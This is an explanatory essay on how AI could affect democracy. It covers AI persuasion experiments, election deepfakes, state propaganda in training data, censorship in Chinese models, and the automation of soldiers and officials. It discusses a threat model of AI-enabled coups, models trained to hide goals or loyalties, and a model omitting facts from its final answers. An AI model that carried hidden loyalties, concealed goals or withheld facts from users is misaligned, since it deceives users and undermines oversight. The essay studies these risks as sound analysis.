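By 2026 AI could also beat expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After more coaching, the debaters could match an AI limited to writing as slowly and briefly as a person, so the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say in the time available. Participants were very poor at noticing which persuaders made false claims.

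In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the conversations' effects on attitudes and on actions were not correlated, so a large shift in reported opinions is weak evidence that people will vote differently.

### From experiments to election campaigns

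Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, while campaigns have to win voters' attention. Participants in the British experiments often talked for longer than they had to, which suggests they found the conversations interesting. Even so, the typical persuasive conversation in the debaters study took 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long. People who volunteer for online studies may also be easier to reach than people who avoid politics.

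Participants in the elections study knew the AI would try to persuade them, so its effect in an ordinary political setting is unclear (Nature Asia, 2025). Perceived bias would be another problem for a chatbot with a party's name on it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive to people who believed it was politically biased against them.

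Effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the human-versus-AI experiments 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign would have to reach people shortly before they voted, or keep talking to them.

So far, few people use chatbots for election information. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 midterms. They also cite Jonathan Nagler's finding that people ask chatbots for political facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than they ask whom to vote for.

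A calculation with invented numbers shows how much reach matters. Suppose 10 million people vote, and a party gets 3% of them to have a long conversation with its chatbot. If 4 in 100 of those people switch to the party from its rival, the party gains 12,000 votes and the rival loses 12,000, which changes the gap between them by 0.24 percentage points. If the rival reaches 2% of voters with an equally good chatbot, the net change shrinks to 0.08 points. Now suppose half of all voters use an AI assistant with a slight slant toward one party, and 1 in 100 of them switch to that party from its rival as a result. The gap changes by 1 point, which is more than Trump's margin in any of the three states that decided the 2016 election.

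Competition between campaigns could leave the companies that build AI with more influence than the campaigns that use it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides rely on the same few models, the companies can give one side an advantage by deciding which positions the models will produce arguments for.

### Deepfakes since 2024

Many experts expected fabricated images and recordings, known as deepfakes, to do great damage in 2024. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), the American presidential race was supposed to be the "first AI election", with a flood of deepfakes and invented evidence of fraud. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation the world's most severe short-term risk.

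Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted no such catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they reviewed the known uses of AI to make political content in that year's elections worldwide. Half of the uses were not deceptive, and people could have made the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that demand for false stories matters more than supply. Schneier agrees in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, arguing that people share such stories partly as a social signal.

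The best-known American deepfake of 2024 was a phone call in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. Nobody repeated this on a similar scale. AI also did little to spread the claims that immigrants were eating people's pets and that the federal government was mishandling hurricane relief, two of the main falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks.

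This is good evidence that the predicted flood of deepfakes did not arrive, but weaker evidence that deepfakes had no effect, because a list of known cases misses those that people shared privately. PolitiFact also quotes the political scientist Daniel Schiff, who thinks deepfakes helped stir up hostility between parties. Deepfakes can do that without fooling anyone, and Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, find that only a fraction of political deepfakes are meant to deceive.

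In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. Experts had feared this kind of last-minute fake most, but Connolly won with 63% of the vote.

In the 2026 American midterms, campaigns and their allies made AI-generated fakes and broadcast them as advertisements. By early October, Franz and Ridout (2026) had counted almost 170 of these ads and $80 million of spending on them (*We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*). Two weeks later, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reported that spending had passed $137 million, and that most of the ads came from Republicans and showed Democrats in invented scenes. Disclosure laws vary from state to state, and Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads*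 (2026) found that most of the ads did not tell viewers where the material came from.

James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents most often faked with AI, won his Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concluded that the ads had failed. They clearly did not prevent losses for the party that used them most. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, so if an ad took one or two points from a candidate, the effect would be very hard to detect from the results. Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

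### Coordinated AI accounts

Flooding social media with posts can work even if nobody believes a particular post. Governments did this before they had AI. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million posts a year, mostly to praise the country and change the subject. AI makes each post cheaper and lets every fake account hold its own conversations.

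AI accounts can pass as people. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum, posing as invented people such as a trauma counsellor. They reported that no user suggested AI might have written the comments. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 of their stories in news outlets around the world. Some real outlets published them before OpenAI stopped the operation.

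Neither case shows that fake accounts changed what the public believed. A hundred stories in small outlets reach few people, and platforms can respond to more convincing fakes by making users prove who they are. If they don't, fake accounts could mislead politicians as well as voters, because a legislator who reads thousands of angry comments can't easily tell how many citizens wrote them.

Suspicion of flooding can also harm an election. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence agencies reported that a coordinated TikTok campaign had promoted the surprise winner, the nationalist Călin Georgescu. The public evidence did not establish that the campaign had decided the result, or how much of it involved AI. The authorities then barred Georgescu from the repeat election, which the pro-European Nicușor Dan won in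 May 2025. The judges may have been right, but a government trying to stay in power could make the same accusation against an opponent who had won honestly.

### Doubts about real evidence

People who know that AI can fake a recording may stop believing real ones. This could happen even if deepfakes fooled no one, so counts of deepfakes don't measure it. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Harris. Verdict describes a British case from the same year in which a video of the Labour politician Rachael Maskell defending migration looked like a deepfake because her lips did not match her words. The footage was real, but it was from 2015 and people were sharing it as if it were new.

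In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can exploit such doubts. Politicians who dismissed a scandal as misinformation kept more support if people had only read about it, but not if they had seen a video. The researchers ran the experiments before realistic AI video was common, so video evidence may now protect the public less.

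Chatbots are not much help in checking whether media is AI-generated. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested six of them in 2026. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that they consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

General distrust would mostly help politicians who have something to hide. An incumbent who faces a real recording of a bribe needs only enough doubt to keep their own supporters, and Graham and Svolik found that few Americans punish their own side anyway. Accountability could therefore weaken even if elections stayed just as clean.

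### State influence on AI assistants

#### State media in training data

AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text from the web. State media are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access, so governments can influence models without any power over the companies.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public set of training data for Chinese state propaganda. They looked for wording that matched newspaper articles that followed government scripts, or articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning some political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known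 government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the material.

The researchers then gave a small open model, Llama 2, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of its answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect in the same direction.

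The evidence for commercial models is indirect because their training data is secret. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Reviewers who did not know which language each answer came from judged the Chinese one more favourable to the government 75% of the time, and they saw no such difference on other subjects. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models tended to be more favourable to the government in that language if the country's press was less free. Newer models show the same pattern. People who write in a language may view their country more kindly for reasons unrelated to the state, and the researchers accept that no single part of their evidence is decisive.

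Assistants that search the web may have a similar bias. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) covers seven AI systems. When users in 16 countries asked questions in their national language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. But a second dataset showed no overall preference for state media.

Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional, but governments now have a reason to seek it. In 2024, French officials exposed a Russian network of more than 190 websites that spread propaganda in several languages. Even if few people visit such sites, AI companies may collect their text for training. Developers can filter it out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filtered Russian propaganda from its training data, and they knew of no one who had done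 this before.

#### Censorship in Chinese models

China also regulates models directly. Since 2023, companies have needed official approval before they release an AI service to the public, and its answers must uphold "core socialist values". For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and no other model refused more than 3% of the time. Some answers were false, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

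The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so greater general caution or lower capability among Chinese models wouldn't fully explain it. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation caused the gap, but the Chinese model with the fewest refusals was the only one that predated the rules.

Chinese models seem especially likely to refuse to help people organise. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same requests set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also refused requests to help organise collective action more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the action was peaceful and supported the government. Human censors in China have long made a similar distinction, because people who can assemble for the government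 can also assemble against it. If citizens come to rely on AI to write leaflets and plan meetings, a refusal makes it harder for them to act together.

Omitted facts are harder to notice than a refusal to answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, sometimes includes sensitive facts in its reasoning but leaves them out of its final answer. Companies in other countries that build on open Chinese models may include these restrictions in their own products without realising it.

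Other models have political leanings too. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* that Western, Chinese and Russian models refuse to answer questions or omit information about political figures, mostly in ways that suit the provider's home audience. China differs in that the state sets the limits and every approved assistant has to follow them.

### Propaganda without competition

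When parties compete freely, each side's propaganda partly cancels the other's. A government that controls the main sources of information avoids this, and its propaganda can have a large effect. During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, only some areas could receive NTV, the one national television channel independent of the government. The economists Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya estimated that access to NTV lowered the vote for the government's party by about 9 percentage points, far more than a campaign chatbot could plausibly achieve. A state-controlled company took over NTV in 2001.

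Censorship can work without blocking everything. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, and most hardly used it to read foreign news. When the researchers temporarily rewarded students for reading it, many kept reading after the rewards ended and became more critical of the government. An AI assistant that leaves things out could strongly affect people like these, who would be open to other information but aren't looking for it.

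Official assistants would still have limited influence. People who distrust state television may also distrust a state chatbot, and no assistant can persuade shoppers that food prices have fallen when they have not. Waight and colleagues worry more about hidden sources, because a user who would discount an article in a party newspaper may accept the same claim from a foreign company's assistant.

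An elected government could gain some of this power by pressuring a few companies. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI acknowledged that a change to its software had steered its chatbot, Grok, towards a particular political topic. One change to a popular assistant can reach all its users at once, whereas newspapers with different owners rarely all change their political positions overnight.

For now, people in democracies can choose among AI assistants and have plenty of other news sources. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* that even American models differ noticeably in their values. This variety protects voters only while the companies remain independent of the government and of one another. In Hungary, Orbán's allies bought up much of the press while elections continued, and a leader who followed his example today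 would have good reason to want allies to own AI companies too.

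## Whether rulers could do without loyal soldiers, police and officials

A ruler who can't persuade people may still try to force them, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers, police and officials can refuse to help. A ruler who could give their work to machines might no longer need their consent.

### When security forces refused and when they fired

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The government had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, but nobody fired. Some militiamen had stayed at home, and three local party officials had joined a public appeal for calm. The commanders had no clear instructions from Berlin and held their men back. A month later, a party spokesman mistakenly announced that East Germans could cross the border immediately. Harald Jäger, who ran passport control at one Berlin crossing,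 could not get a clear order from his superiors and let the crowd through.

China's government faced the same problem that year but overcame it. In May, crowds blocked the first troops sent into Beijing, and Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters. The government replaced and later imprisoned him, and brought in more troops from several parts of the country. On the night of 3 June, troops including Xu's former army shot their way into the city centre, killing hundreds of people and possibly many more.

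In South Korea, hesitation by soldiers and police was enough to let legislators end martial law. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly, which can end martial law by a majority vote. Legislators climbed fences to get in, and about two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 members voted to end it. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to have legislators dragged out, and that he had not done so. Another officer testified that he had told reinforcements to wait before they reached the building. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the outcome partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

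One general's refusal did little in Beijing because the government could find other men. Refusal is the strongest check when replacements are scarce or time is short. Obedient machines would weaken that check by supplying replacements and acting without delay. In Seoul, troops who followed every order at once might have reached the chamber before the vote.

Soldiers who disobey don't always help democracy, however. Egypt's army declined to save the dictator Hosni Mubarak in 2011, then overthrew his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi, two years later. Armies that need fewer people might also produce fewer ordinary coups, such as those in Mali, because ambitious officers would have fewer soldiers to lead.

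### Civil resistance and defection

Large protests give soldiers a reason to change sides. Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance* describes a study by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns to overthrow governments or free territories between 1900 and 2006. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attracted more people, and police and soldiers are less likely to shoot at an unarmed crowd, especially one that may include their relatives. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected, though this is probably partly because soldiers have good reason to abandon a government that already looks likely to fall.

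Revolutions have become less likely to succeed. According to figures from Chenoweth in Peace Magazine, 8% of violent revolutions and fewer than 34% of nonviolent ones have succeeded since 2010. Greater brutality does not fully explain the decline. Peace Science Digest reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006, but that mass killings of nonviolent movements had become less frequent. Chenoweth thinks governments have become more skilful at countering these movements, partly by "reinforcing the loyalty of elites" (quoted in Waging Nonviolence, 2017). In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth also blames changes in the movements themselves.

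The success rate of violent revolutions has fallen proportionally even more than that of nonviolent ones, so governments may have become harder to overthrow by any method. Both declines happened before AI could replace any soldiers. But a ruler who buys the loyalty of generals and police chiefs has to keep paying them, and automation would reduce the number of people to pay.

Automation could make an unlawful order more likely to succeed by reducing the number of officials who can block it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an order needs the cooperation of ten officials, each of whom has a 90% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is about 35%. If automation leaves only two officials who could block the order, the chance that it goes through rises to 81%, even though each official is no more likely to obey than before. Real officials watch one another,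 so refusal can spread quickly, as it did in Leipzig, or not at all.

### How AI could replace people who might refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The three researchers mean systems far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, which would outperform top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking.

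Their simplest worry is that leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey them personally. They do not expect this to happen by default, because lawyers, legislators and the public will want government systems to follow the law. But a president can also legitimately expect obedience, and a system that must follow both the law and the president needs a rule for conflicts between them. That rule is hard to write for a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree about what the law is. In a war, an army might start using the system before anyone had agreed on the rule.

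Someone who helps to build an AI system could also give it a hidden loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the government while working for someone else. Researchers have already trained models to conceal a goal until they can act on it. In 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought it would be very difficult to give a leading model a hidden loyalty without colleagues noticing. They expect it to become easier if AI takes over the development of new models and fewer people see the work. Detection methods should improve too, so hidden loyalty is a less certain danger than open loyalty to a leader, which needs no deception.

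Their last worry is that only a few people could have access to the most powerful systems. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. They are likely to hold back the most dangerous ones for longer, for good reasons, but if nobody outside one company or ministry can use a system, neither can the people who might check what its owners are doing.

#### A sudden coup or a slower route

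These changes could lead to two different events. One is a sudden coup, in which a small group would use machines in place of the soldiers it could not persuade. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but few in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Automated forces could remove the protection this loyalty provides.

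The slower route starts with a leader who wins an election and then gives AI the work of officials who might delay, leak or refuse an order. Governments also have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a tax authority that can audit only a few charities a year could audit every charity that criticises the president. Forethought is especially worried about AI replacing staff in bodies meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. Each step might be legal, or close to it, but together they would move the country towards authoritarian rule.

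The slower route seems the more immediate danger. It requires AI that can do office work, which is improving quickly, and it resembles how democracy declined in Hungary. Viktor Orbán didn't need AI there because he filled institutions with human allies, but AI could provide an unlimited supply of competent loyalists, which few parties have. Today, when a leader dismisses 10,000 experienced officials, services usually get worse and voters notice.

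### Will armies automate quickly?

Armies are cautious about machines that could kill the wrong people, and many have taken decades to replace old equipment. Forethought argues that fear of falling behind a rival will overcome this caution, particularly if AI speeds up weapons research. Its researchers add that the risk could be serious even if an army were only partly automated, since past coups have needed only a small part of the armed forces.

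Weapons that work without a human decision for each target have existed for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, searches for radar transmitters and attacks them without anyone approving each target. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can follow a target chosen by a person through the last part of the flight, after jamming has cut the radio link. A Ukrainian brigade said in July 2025 that it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers, but people were steering the machines remotely.

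No government is known to have machines that could police a city by themselves. Police at a demonstration have to tell protesters from passers-by and decide whom to arrest, which is harder for a machine than picking out a radar transmitter. Iran's government still needed armed men in January 2026. But remote control weakens the check that soldiers and police place on rulers long before full autonomy does. Drone operators can refuse orders, but one operator may replace several soldiers and never has to face the crowd.

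American policy in 2026 favoured wider military use of AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The committee urged the military to "maximize uses" of AI and proposed a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. The administration had proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's main weapons-testing office by two-thirds. This supports Forethought's prediction about competition, although buying machines is much easier than getting them to work in battle.

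#### Machines need people to maintain them

Drones need batteries, spare parts and mechanics, and AI systems need electricity and chips, so technicians could refuse to work for an illegitimate government. Forethought responds that robots could eventually do physical work too. Its researchers cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but they acknowledge that matching people at every task would require major technical progress.

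Until then, the need for people to maintain the machines limits how long someone could rule with them. This limit offers much less protection in the first hours of a crisis. A soldier who refuses to shoot saves lives immediately, but a mechanics' strike has no effect until equipment starts to fail. By then, the new rulers may have found other mechanics or frightened the strikers back to work.

### Rivals with AI of their own

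Legislatures, courts, newspapers, state governments and opposition parties could also use AI, for example to find illegal orders in a mass of documents or to protect their computers from attack. Forethought agrees that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had similar systems. But it argues that access may narrow because leading models keep getting more expensive to build, a company whose AI improves itself could get far ahead of its competitors, and a government might merge the leading projects in the name of national security.

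Rising costs would not necessarily leave only one AI developer, since several very rich companies can afford them. A government merger of the developers would be more dangerous, because it would remove competitors and put the remaining developer under the executive. But even with equal access to AI, a court would not have as much power as the executive. The South Korean legislators won because soldiers and the president eventually accepted their vote, and better legal advice would not have helped them against troops determined to ignore that vote.

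### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, which might preserve the check that human refusal provides or even improve on it. Rulers can coerce soldiers by threatening their families, but this would not work on an AI system, and every copy of a model could apply the same rule. But every copy would also share any gap in that rule. A human army has thousands of people who judge orders differently, so some may refuse an order that others would obey.

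Forethought supports training of this kind but doubts it would be enough. Today's military systems follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for making sure the instructions are legal. Commanders may not want a system that overrules them in battle, and a leader could invent a legal justification good enough for the system to comply. Refusing unlawful orders also gives little protection against the slower route, in which a legislature controlled by the leader's party changes the law first.

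#### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Defense Department were in a dispute over the company's insistence on limits to how its models could be used. Anthropic had signed a contract with the department in 2024 and renewed it in 2025. According to Security Management's *Legal Report*, the contract excluded fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for new terms in all the department's AI contracts, and the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

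Anthropic would not give up the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the guardrails needed for autonomous weapons did not yet exist. A department spokesman replied that the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. Security Management reports that Hegseth threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force it to remove its safeguards. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

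On 27 February, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred its other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The administration now calls the department the Department of War.) Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws and got opposite results.

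| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation during the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Ruled for Anthropic, including on free speech and due process |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

MeriTalk reported the California ruling as a permanent block on the designation, but the Washington court was considering a separate power under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, summarises the majority's reasons. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad. The judges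 found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic for supporting AI regulation. They held that it was up to the president and the defence secretary to balance the risks. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed several rulings of this kind since 2018.

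The majority has a serious democratic argument. Voters elect the president but not the head of an AI company, and an army that depends on a supplier's permission is not fully under civilian control. But an "all lawful purposes" standard protects citizens only as well as the law does, and the law has gaps. For example, it lets agencies buy location data without a warrant.

The dispute also weakens Forethought's argument that contract terms are a fairly durable safeguard because a government can't change them on its own. Anthropic kept its terms but lost the customer. A supplier's refusal works only while the government has no acceptable alternative. General Xu's refusal similarly failed once Beijing had other troops.

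Employees may be a better check than contracts. Staff at OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic even though their employers compete with it. If enough engineers at every leading company refused to work on a system, the government would have trouble replacing them. The engineers would lose this leverage if AI could do their work.

### Human control and other safeguards

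Governments often promise that people will stay in control of military AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Arms Control Association notes that this phrase has never been clearly defined. The Senate committee's draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system and shut it down, and that the system record how it selected targets. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft drew partly on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

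These rules are mainly meant to prevent accidents and unlawful killing in war. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) points out that keeping a person in the "kill chain", the series of decisions before a lethal strike, only partly answers the concern about democracy. A force of 10,000 machines that obeys one president is under human control, but it removes the need for many people to cooperate, and that need protected Leipzig and Seoul.

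Rules that preserve this number would therefore do more for democracy. Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to command enough military AI for a coup. Different officers could each control small groups of machines, or large operations could require approval from several people, perhaps with a court able to veto them. Armies already divide authority this way, so the idea is fairly practical. It would cause delays, which generals will resist most in wartime, when hasty automation is also most dangerous.

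The researchers also suggest, more tentatively, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. Such a ban would be easy to understand, and soldiers, journalists and judges could all recognise a violation. American law already restricts the army's role in policing, but the Insurrection Act lets the president override the restriction in some emergencies. A similar exception to a ban on autonomous weapons would let the leader it is meant to restrain decide when it applies.

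Hidden loyalties need other safeguards. Independent auditors could examine a model, its training data and the code used to build it, and the government could buy from several developers so that one compromised system would not affect everything. But buying from several developers also makes any one company's refusal easier to ignore. This drawback is smaller if the law imposes the same limits on every supplier. Congress could set such limits for domestic surveillance, but the committee's draft was less specific about surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals.

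Governments could guard against the slower route by requiring a named human official to approve decisions such as removing a voter from the rolls or opening an investigation of a political group. The official would need legal protection for saying no and enough time to examine each case. Someone who reviews 2,000 AI recommendations a day is unlikely to refuse many. Spreading responsibility across many offices also helps. Thousands of state and local offices run American elections, so a president cannot automate election work with one order. A country with a single national election agency has more reason to protect the agency's staff.

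Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Its best answer is that many people would seize power only if an opportunity arose, so rules that prevent such opportunities could work even if someone with a plan could eventually dismantle them. This argument is more convincing for a sudden coup than for slow backsliding, where an elected leader can remove one rule at a time and defend each change as more efficient. Legislators can at least write the rules before they know which party will control the machines, while both sides still have a reason to want limits.

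## What past democratic breakdowns imply for the coming decades

The need for such safeguards depends partly on how often democracies break down without AI. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. For democracies, a useful base rate is the annual hazard, the probability that a democracy that has survived so far breaks down in a given year. If there are 100 comparable democracies at the start of a year and two break down during it, the hazard is 2%.

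If a democracy's annual hazard of breakdown stays constant, its expected life is one divided by that hazard, so a 2% hazard implies 50 years. Przeworski (2004), in *Capitalism, Development, and Democracy*, calculated these lifetimes for the second half of the twentieth century, using incomes in 1985 dollars. Democracies with incomes below $1,000 per person had a hazard of 8.9% and an expected life of about 11 years. The hazard was 3.7% between $1,001 and $3,000, which implies 27 years, and 1.6% between $3,001 and $6,055, which implies 61 years. The last figure was Argentina's income around the time of its 1976 coup. Przeworski wrote that "democracy lasts forever" above that level, because thirty-five democracies had spent a total of about 1,000 years there and none broke down.

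### Income and democratic age

Boix counted 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007. Half happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, a third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none above $10,000. These amounts appear to be in 1996 dollars. The counts alone don't show that poorer democracies were more likely to break down, because most breakdowns would also happen in poor countries if most democracies were poor. Przeworski's figures account for the number of years democracies spent at each income, and they also show a higher risk of breakdown in poorer countries.

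Wealth could protect democracy for several reasons. Boix argues that growth has nearly eliminated the extreme poverty that used to cause riots, revolutions and coups. By his calculation, over 90% of people in Europe and North America now have an income at least as high as that of someone near the top of the distribution in the early nineteenth century. Przeworski thinks people in a rich democracy have too much to lose from a fight over dictatorship.

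It is also possible that wealth does not protect democracy at all, and that countries with good institutions tend to become both rich and democratic. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2004) found that the link between income and democracy in the post-war period disappeared after accounting for fixed differences between countries. The study covers countries' overall level of democracy, while Przeworski's claim is only about whether existing democracies survive. A forecaster can use income as a predictor without settling this dispute, provided that rich countries keep the other features that have protected their democracies.

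In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) estimated how income, economic growth, years of democracy, past breakdowns and several other characteristics affect the risk that a democracy fails. Richer, faster-growing and longer-established democracies were much less likely to break down. Depending on the democracy index used, 65% to 73% of breakdowns happened in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000 in 2011 prices. Excluding foreign occupations, Treisman found no breakdown at an income above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years of democracy.

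Because the United States had an income of about $55,000 per person in 2018, Treisman estimated its annual risk of democratic breakdown at only 0.04% using Polity's definition of democracy and 0.07% using V-Dem's. Among democracies that did fail, the lowest estimate on Polity's data was 0.21%, for Greece in 1949. For the American risk to match Chile's in 1972, the year before its coup, the US economy would have had to shrink by 62% in a year on the Polity model or 42% on the V-Dem model.

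Other indices gave very different results. The estimated chance that the United States would lose Freedom House's Free rating was 0.6% a year, while the estimate from a fourth index, which records whether countries hold competitive elections, was about one in five million. The indices measure somewhat different events, but such a wide range also shows that exact figures mean little for events this rare. Treisman himself warns against taking them too seriously.

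Polity classified the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020. Treisman thinks this decision broke Polity's own rules, and he leaves it out. He may be right, but if Polity was right, an event with an estimated chance of about one in 2,500 a year under the model happened almost immediately.

### Richer democracies that have declined

Democracies have already failed at incomes above some of the apparently safe thresholds. In the 2011 prices that Treisman uses, Przeworski's threshold of $6,055 is roughly $13,000, and Boix's $10,000 is roughly $14,000. Turkey had an income of about $19,000 when it stopped qualifying as a democracy on one index in 2018, and Hungary had about $26,000 when V-Dem reclassified it the same year. The income of the richest democracy to fail has therefore about doubled since Przeworski wrote. Treisman's limit of $26,000 is Hungary's income, so it would rise if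 a richer democracy failed.

Przeworski's income threshold is about $18,000 in 2025 dollars, so Hungary, at $25,703, was a real exception. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* (Kaufman, 2025) puts the threshold at $35,966, which would leave Hungary below it, but Kaufman adjusts for inflation from 1975, while Przeworski's figure is in 1985 dollars. The error doesn't affect Kaufman's main point that the United States, with an income of $89,678 per person, is by far the richest democracy to have faced a serious threat. He considers its wealth a major but fallible protection.

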